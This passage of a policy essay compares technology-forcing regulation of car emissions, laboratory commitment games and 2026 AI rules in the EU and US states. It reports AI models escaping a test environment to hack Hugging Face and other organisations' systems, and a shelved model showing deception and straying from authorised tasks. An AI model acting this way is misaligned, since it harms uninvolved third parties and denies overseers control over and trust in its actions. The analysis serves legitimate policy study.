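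Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, trace how the 1970 Act led to the new emission controls, and Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare that history with the airbag rule. They argue that how a government implements such a mandate strongly affects what technology it produces. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise Gerard and Lave's explanation, from an earlier paper, that car makers found the EPA harder to fight because it needed Congress to grant any delay beyond the single year the Act allowed, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own standard.

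This is the theory's point about commitment, that firms have more reason to prepare for a rule when fewer people can waive it. But we can't measure how much credibility mattered from two case histories. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso object that the explanation ignores the technology itself, although converters and airbags posed different engineering problems and required different kinds of cooperation between car makers and suppliers.

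Another part of the same Act supports Gerard and Lave's explanation. It set air quality deadlines, which the states had to meet by controlling local pollution sources. McGarity (1994), in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, argues that these deadlines lost their power to force new technology as it became clear that the EPA would extend or ignore them. The car limits were also delayed, but the 1973 extension came with interim limits stricter than those already in force, so a firm that did nothing could not have sold its 1975 cars. The later postponements put less pressure on firms because they left the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits unchanged until 1980.

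A firm deadline can still fail if it is too demanding. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) reviews the research and lists twelve conditions that favour innovation. These include a credible threat of enforcement and little prospect of higher authorities forcing the regulator to relax, but also that firms can see a promising way to comply. California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars did not meet this last condition. It produced a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but few new vehicles, and the state had to scale it back.

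### What a single case cannot separate

The record supports both channels. Chrysler did little and was excused, while General Motors and Ford did a great deal in case they were not excused. The record can't show how much any of the three would have done if relief had been impossible.

There is better evidence on whether the limits worked at all. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, find that new American vehicles emit over 99 per cent less air pollution per mile than when standards began in the 1960s. They compare California's limits with the national ones, and limits for different pollutants, model years and kinds of vehicle, and estimate that the standards caused between half and all of the fall. The expectation of delay therefore did not destroy the incentive to innovate, but it may have slowed innovation, which these comparisons do not measure.

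Lateness does not prove under-investment either, because that depends on what the best date would have been. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that bringing forward a later round of limits, from the 2000s, by one year would have been worth $25–30 billion to society. Delay can therefore be expensive, but so were the first limits in the 1970s. In *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, Bresnahan and Yao (1985) estimate that the hidden costs of those first limits, in the form of worse cars, exceeded the cost of the equipment and of the extra fuel. The hidden costs fell sharply as the technology improved, which is an argument for some delay.

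Around the same time, the car makers settled a 1969 government lawsuit that accused them of colluding to suppress emission controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the settlement barred them from sharing research on the subject. Yao's model of these same rules assumes that manufacturers hold back together, so the settlement could have increased research even without the deadline. The settlement also made it harder for the EPA to find out what was feasible, because no firm knew what the others could do.

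### Do people reason backwards?

Laboratory games can isolate one assumption at a time. The classic test of backward induction is the centipede game. In the version in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger of two piles of money, which ends the game, or passes, which doubles both piles and gives the other player the next turn.

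The first player can take 40 cents and leave the second player 10. If both players pass on every move of a four-move game, the first gets $6.40 and the second $1.60. But the second player does better by taking $3.20 on the last move, so the first player should take $1.60 on the move before that, and so on back to the start. Backward induction therefore predicts that the first player takes the 40 cents immediately.

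Students in California played 662 games in which theory predicts that the first player will take the money immediately. That happened in only 37 games, and in 23 both players passed every time. Quadrupling the stakes in the four-move game raised the share that ended on the first move from 7 to 15 per cent. Most pairs earned more than the theory predicts because the first player passed.

Passing is not necessarily a failure of reasoning, since a player who expects the other to pass can earn more by passing too. Chess players are a useful check because they are practised at thinking ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij, in *Field Centipedes* (2009), found that 69 per cent of highly ranked players stopped at the first move, and that every grandmaster did. Levitt, List and Sadoff, in *Checkmate* (2011), found that chess players almost never stopped there. Their players also played a game in which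 two people take turns adding a small number to a total and whoever reaches 100 wins. Beliefs about the opponent's kindness don't matter in that game, and many of the players solved it by reasoning backwards. How someone played one game did not predict how they played the other, so the centipede game seems to measure something besides the ability to reason backwards.

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues had pairs of players bargain over $5, which shrank to $2.50 and then $1.25 if they failed to agree. A first player who works backwards from the last round should offer about $1.25, but the average offer was about $2.11. The amounts were hidden in boxes on a screen, so the experimenters could see which boxes players opened and in what order. Most players concentrated on the first round, and in some games they never opened the later boxes, which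 they needed to solve the game backwards. After a short lesson in the method, players made offers close to the prediction, at least when they were bargaining with a computer.

### Does hold-up cut investment as much as predicted?

The investment game in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) is the simplest laboratory version of hold-up. One player has $10 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. A selfish stranger returns nothing, so a player who foresees this sends nothing, although sending all $10 would produce the most money in total.

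Of 32 players, 30 sent something. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66. *Trust Games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 such experiments with more than 23,000 participants. On average, players sent half their money, and the strangers returned 37 per cent of the tripled sum, about $1.11 for every dollar sent. Hold-up therefore reduces investment substantially, but only by about half as much as the theory predicts.

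A promise can help even when nothing enforces it. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg let a first player either take a safe payment or rely on a second player, who could then choose a fair or a selfish action. Without messages, 56 per cent of first players relied on the second player, and 44 per cent of second players chose the fair action. When second players could send a note beforehand, which in the theory should have no effect, the figures rose to 74 and 67 per cent.

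In a few experiments, the player who moves second acts as a government. Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters, in *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (1995), had one player decide how much of a crop to plant and another, the ruler, set the tax on it. The pair did better when the ruler had to fix the tax before planting. Arifovic and Sargent (2003) had one person set inflation while several others tried to forecast it, as in Kydland and Prescott's theory. Even when policymakers could not commit, they often brought inflation close to the level that a committed government would choose, though some later let it rise again. Experience and reputation seem to partly substitute for commitment.

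In the tax game, the danger is that the government takes too much. A product regulator may instead be tempted to forgive too much, which is closer to the ultimatum game. Responders in that game commonly refuse very low offers out of resentment, even though refusing leaves them with less money. A human regulator might likewise block a careless developer even when approval would be better for everybody, so the threat to block could be more credible than the theory predicts.

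### From students to car makers

Large firms probably behave more as the theory predicts than students do. They have more money at stake, they face the same regulator repeatedly, and they employ people to predict what it will do. They also make decisions in groups. When Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2004) had small groups play the centipede game against each other, the groups stopped earlier than individuals did, which is closer to the theory's prediction. Firms may also be less generous, since a manager who spends shareholders' money on a safeguard out of goodwill has to justify it. The kindness that sustains investment in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that hold-up will be mild between a company and an agency.

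The laboratory findings about punishment may be the least applicable to real regulators. A student who refuses an insulting offer gives up a few dollars and hurts one other person. Ruckelshaus had grave doubts about Chrysler, but a refusal would have hurt thousands of employees who had no part in the company's decisions.

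## Which game AI developers face under the rules of 2026

Ruckelshaus could block a car before it went on sale. The governments that regulate advanced AI in 2026 mostly lack that power, and the regulator usually acts after the developer has built, tested and released its model.

### Europe's turn comes after release

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread across the Union. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains the timing. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The game now runs in this order:

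1. The developer notifies the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of these models.
2. It assesses and reduces the risks. Meanwhile, the Commission's AI Office discusses its methods with it in "technical compliance dialogues".
3. It releases the model, without needing anyone's approval.
4. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code.
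5. The Commission can require the developer to reduce risks, fine it, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The early notice allows something like the halfway review that would catch a missing safeguard while it was still cheap to add. But the AI Office calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. The office decides when that is, so a developer can still hope that it will give way.

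The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets a developer offer its own remedies during a later, more formal dialogue. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The safeguard worth 20 costs 10 early and 25 late. Suppose a partial late fix would cost 5 and be worth 8. A developer that skipped the safeguard can offer the partial fix, and the Commission has good reason to accept, since the full fix now costs more than it is worth. The developer pays 5 instead of 10, and society's net gain is 3 instead of 10.

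Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If the company saw a one-in-ten chance of paying that, it could justify spending up to €30 million on safeguards to avoid the fine. A recall would cost it far more, but that threat is harder to carry out because a recall would also take the model away from everyone who relies on it.

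Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties. The code reduces their uncertainty about what the review will require but doesn't remove it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that developers may rely on an approved code, but that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

The Act does require an outside assessment before sale for some "high-risk" systems, which are products for sensitive uses. The amended Act makes the Commission responsible for assessing those that the AI Office supervises. These duties cover finished systems, not the general-purpose models underneath them, and have not yet taken effect.

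Belfield (2024) suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments could first require a risk assessment before a large training run, later require their approval for it, and eventually decide whether a risky model may be released. If developers needed approval before training, the regulator would decide before they did most of their spending. Neither the EU nor the American states with new AI laws have adopted this requirement.

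### Three states ask developers to publish and report

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes two of the American laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test for and manage serious risks, and to report incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a similar Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

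| Rule | When it applies | What outsiders learn | Approval before release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, most advanced general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Notice during development; information and access on request | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Compliance documents; an outside assessment of some systems | For some systems |
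| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Published framework; annual independent audit | No |

The state laws leave the developer to set the standard by writing its own framework. If a state penalises the developer only for breaking its promises, the developer has a reason to promise little. In the running model, safeguards of 0.5 cost 20. A developer would promise that level only if the promise brought in at least 20 more from customers or investors, and would keep it only if breaking it cost more than 20.

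Audits make a promise easier to believe, which raises its value, but they also make an ambitious promise riskier. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) list this trade-off as an open question that their simulation of the AI market could address. They expect developers to choose between real disclosure and disclosure for show, and between promising too much, promising too little and making credible commitments. They have not run experiments on either choice.

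New York's fines are also small. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. A fine of that size may get reports filed on time, but it is too small to make companies spend much on safety work. The main effect of the state laws is probably to give customers, courts and other regulators information they can act on.

### A deadline that moved six days before it arrived

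The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. These duties cover uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the final approval on 29 June 2026. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as medical devices or toys have until 2 August 2028.

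According to the regulation, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place, which would have raised the cost of complying. Although the delay looks like a regulator giving way, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). TRT World also mentions reports that large technology companies lobbied for easier rules. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the delay inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet (The Decoder, *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead objects that the duties demand too much and that Brussels has only gained time.

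In the theory of waivers, the regulator waives a requirement because the developer has not finished its own work. In this case, public authorities and standards bodies were responsible for much of the unfinished work. A postponement also rewards waiting much less than a waiver would, because the developer still has to do the work.

Suppose preparing on time costs a company 10, preparing in a rush costs 15, and delaying the spending saves 10 per cent a year. A company that waits saves about 1.2 if the deadline moves by 16 months and loses 5 if it doesn't, so waiting pays only if the company thinks a delay is at least 81 per cent likely. But if it would have to redo half of its work once the standards appeared, preparing early would also cost 15, and waiting would cost nothing extra even if the deadline held. Without standards to work to, a company could reasonably wait even if it expected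 no leniency.

Companies that prepared early should therefore have fared differently from those that waited, and comparing the two groups would be the best test of how the delay affected incentives. The regulation's recitals, which give its reasons, mention a heavier burden than expected but contain no figures on how many companies were ready or how much they had spent. The claim that the delay penalized early investment is plausible but lacks data.

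The final law fixes the new dates whether or not the standards are ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's first proposal as conditional on the standards being ready, so anyone able to slow the standards could also have delayed the duties. But the old date was also fixed in law, and if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

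The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. All the duties then apply. In the running model, a developer earns 40 with no safeguards and 8.75 if it meets the standard, so it would pay up to 31.25 to release its product before the deadline. Afterwards, it would have a reason to avoid safety improvements that count as a significant design change. The effect should be weaker for software that developers must rebuild often to stay competitive.

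Legislators did not change the rules for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review, so the EU kept to its timetable for the most advanced developers. For now, its binding requirements fall mainly on the makers of the underlying models, not on the specialists who adapt them. In Laufer and colleagues' game, that arrangement never reduces safety, but a weak minimum safety requirement for specialists can.

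American federal policy has been less durable. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an executive order required developers to report large training runs. A new president revoked it the following year. A president can undo an order much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, and a developer that began a long project in 2024 expecting the order to last would have been wrong within months. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the two federal bodies best placed to collect reports of AI incidents cannot require them.

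### The first test of the Commission's powers

In July 2026 OpenAI said that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a testing partner had given Claude real internet access by mistake, and the attacks exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services. Checking whether a test environment has internet access is an early safeguard that takes very little effort.

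The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their answers by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone, so we don't yet know whether it will carry out its threats.

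The threat may not cover models still in testing, because the Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes them. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would once a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. However, KultureGeek points to Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of these models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development.

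On the official's reading, a developer's precautions during testing come under review only if they fail, so the review works more like liability than inspection. If a company puts the chance of an escape at one in twenty, and the chance of a fine after an escape at one in two, a €300 million fine has an expected cost of €7.5 million. The fine would give the company reason to spend at most that much on containment, though an escape could do much more harm to other people.

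Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and the disclosures led to the inquiries. Another developer might conclude that saying nothing is safer. The duties to report serious incidents under the AI Act and the state laws are meant to prevent this, but they work only if hiding an incident is likely to leave a developer worse off than reporting it.

Other pressures may make the Commission hesitate. Bloomberg notes that a case against two leading American companies could increase tension with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The amending regulation asks the Commission to provide adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's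 budget process. Still, a firm response in this first case would benefit the Commission beyond the case itself, because every other large developer is watching.

Mehta points out that developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing anything, and that models they never intend to sell remain largely outside formal regulation. Mehta proposes that a developer's obligations should tighten automatically as its models become more capable, more independent and more widely connected. Testing would count for less when testers had less access. For example, an hour with only the public interface might count for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals. These weights are placeholders, and the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, but developers would know in advance which obligations a given increase in capability would trigger.

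### A developer that stopped its own model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks.

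No European or American rule required approval for this model, so OpenAI acted as its own reviewer and blocked a finished product. A game-theoretic model in which the developer leaves all safety work to the regulator would not predict this. OpenAI had several possible reasons. Customers who let a model act on their behalf do not want one that deceives them or strays from its task. OpenAI had also just had to explain the Hugging Face incident, and the Commission's powers were eight weeks old. We cannot tell from a single decision which of these mattered, or whether OpenAI would have blocked the model without a regulator.

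Shelving a model is also a late decision. It shows that OpenAI was willing to act on its tests, but the tests found problems that safety work during development had not prevented. Teams inside a company can face the same game as a developer and a regulator. If the people building the model expect the safety team to catch and fix problems, they have less reason to prevent them.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving its predecessor delayed the company by weeks but did not lose it its place in the market. The same decision would be much harder for a company with no successor ready and a rival close behind. Outsiders also do not know how often developers have released models that failed some of their own tests, and they would need that figure to judge how reliable self-review is.

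### What customers will pay for

Developers also invest in safety because their customers value it. Tsoy models how strong this motive is for a provider that supplies competing firms. After the provider has done its safety training and negotiated its fees, each firm can add its own safety training before it starts selling. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation, and further training reduces this cost with diminishing returns.

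The provider's training is less useful to any one firm than training on that firm's own data. If the provider trains on n units of data, the firm benefits as if it had trained on n^ρ units of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each firm has a target level of safety, k_m, and adds whatever is missing:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

For example, suppose there are eight firms, each with a target of 6, and ρ is one half. A unit of data costs 1, the first unit of the provider's training is free, and the provider charges the firms half of what its work saves them.

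| | Provider's training | Each firm adds | Final safety | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each company acts for itself | 4 | 4 | 6 | 35 |
| Lowest cost for all of them together | 16 | 2 | 6 | 31 |

If the provider spent 16 instead of 4, the extra 12 would save the firms 16 but raise the provider's fees by only 8, so the provider would lose 4. The firms would gain 8, so they could make everyone better off by jointly paying the provider an extra 6. But each firm negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

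In this example, the provider under-invests, but the final products are no less safe because the firms make up the difference. The loss is the extra 4 they spend doing so. If a regulator required the provider to reach 16, the total cost would fall and the products would be just as safe. Only a requirement above 36 would make them safer, because the provider's work alone would then exceed the firms' target. Larger fines for accidents would raise the target, but slowly. With one plausible curve for the benefit of training, the cost of accidents would have to quadruple for the target to double.

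The result depends on customers bearing the harm from accidents. When a model attacks a company that never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face, no customer's contract reflects the harm. The market is therefore likely to supply much more protection against a chatbot's bad advice than against the catastrophic harms that the EU's systemic-risk duties and the state laws mainly address.

Dave and colleagues' simulation also includes a regulator, the media and investors. Language models play six developers, which divide their budgets each month between research, safety and product work. In one example run, the developers spent between about 10 and 44 per cent of their budgets on safety. The market leader then had a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month, but the regulator did not order an audit until five months later. The researchers wrote the rules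 for how customers react, so the run illustrates how the market could punish a developer before a regulator does, but does not measure how strongly real customers would respond.

The main experiment varied whether the tests used to rate models were public or secret, and did not change the regulator's powers. Keeping the tests secret made scores match users' satisfaction more closely on 10 of 13 tests and less closely on the other three. On a test of clinical reasoning, for example, the secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, which developers had concentrated on, and less for medical knowledge. An AI Office that relied on secret tests would need to check that they rewarded the right skills.

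The experiment does not show whether developers spend more on early safeguards when they expect a review. Dave and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot see how real developers divide their research budgets. Without budget figures from before and after August 2026, nobody can say whether the Commission's new powers have changed what developers do during development.
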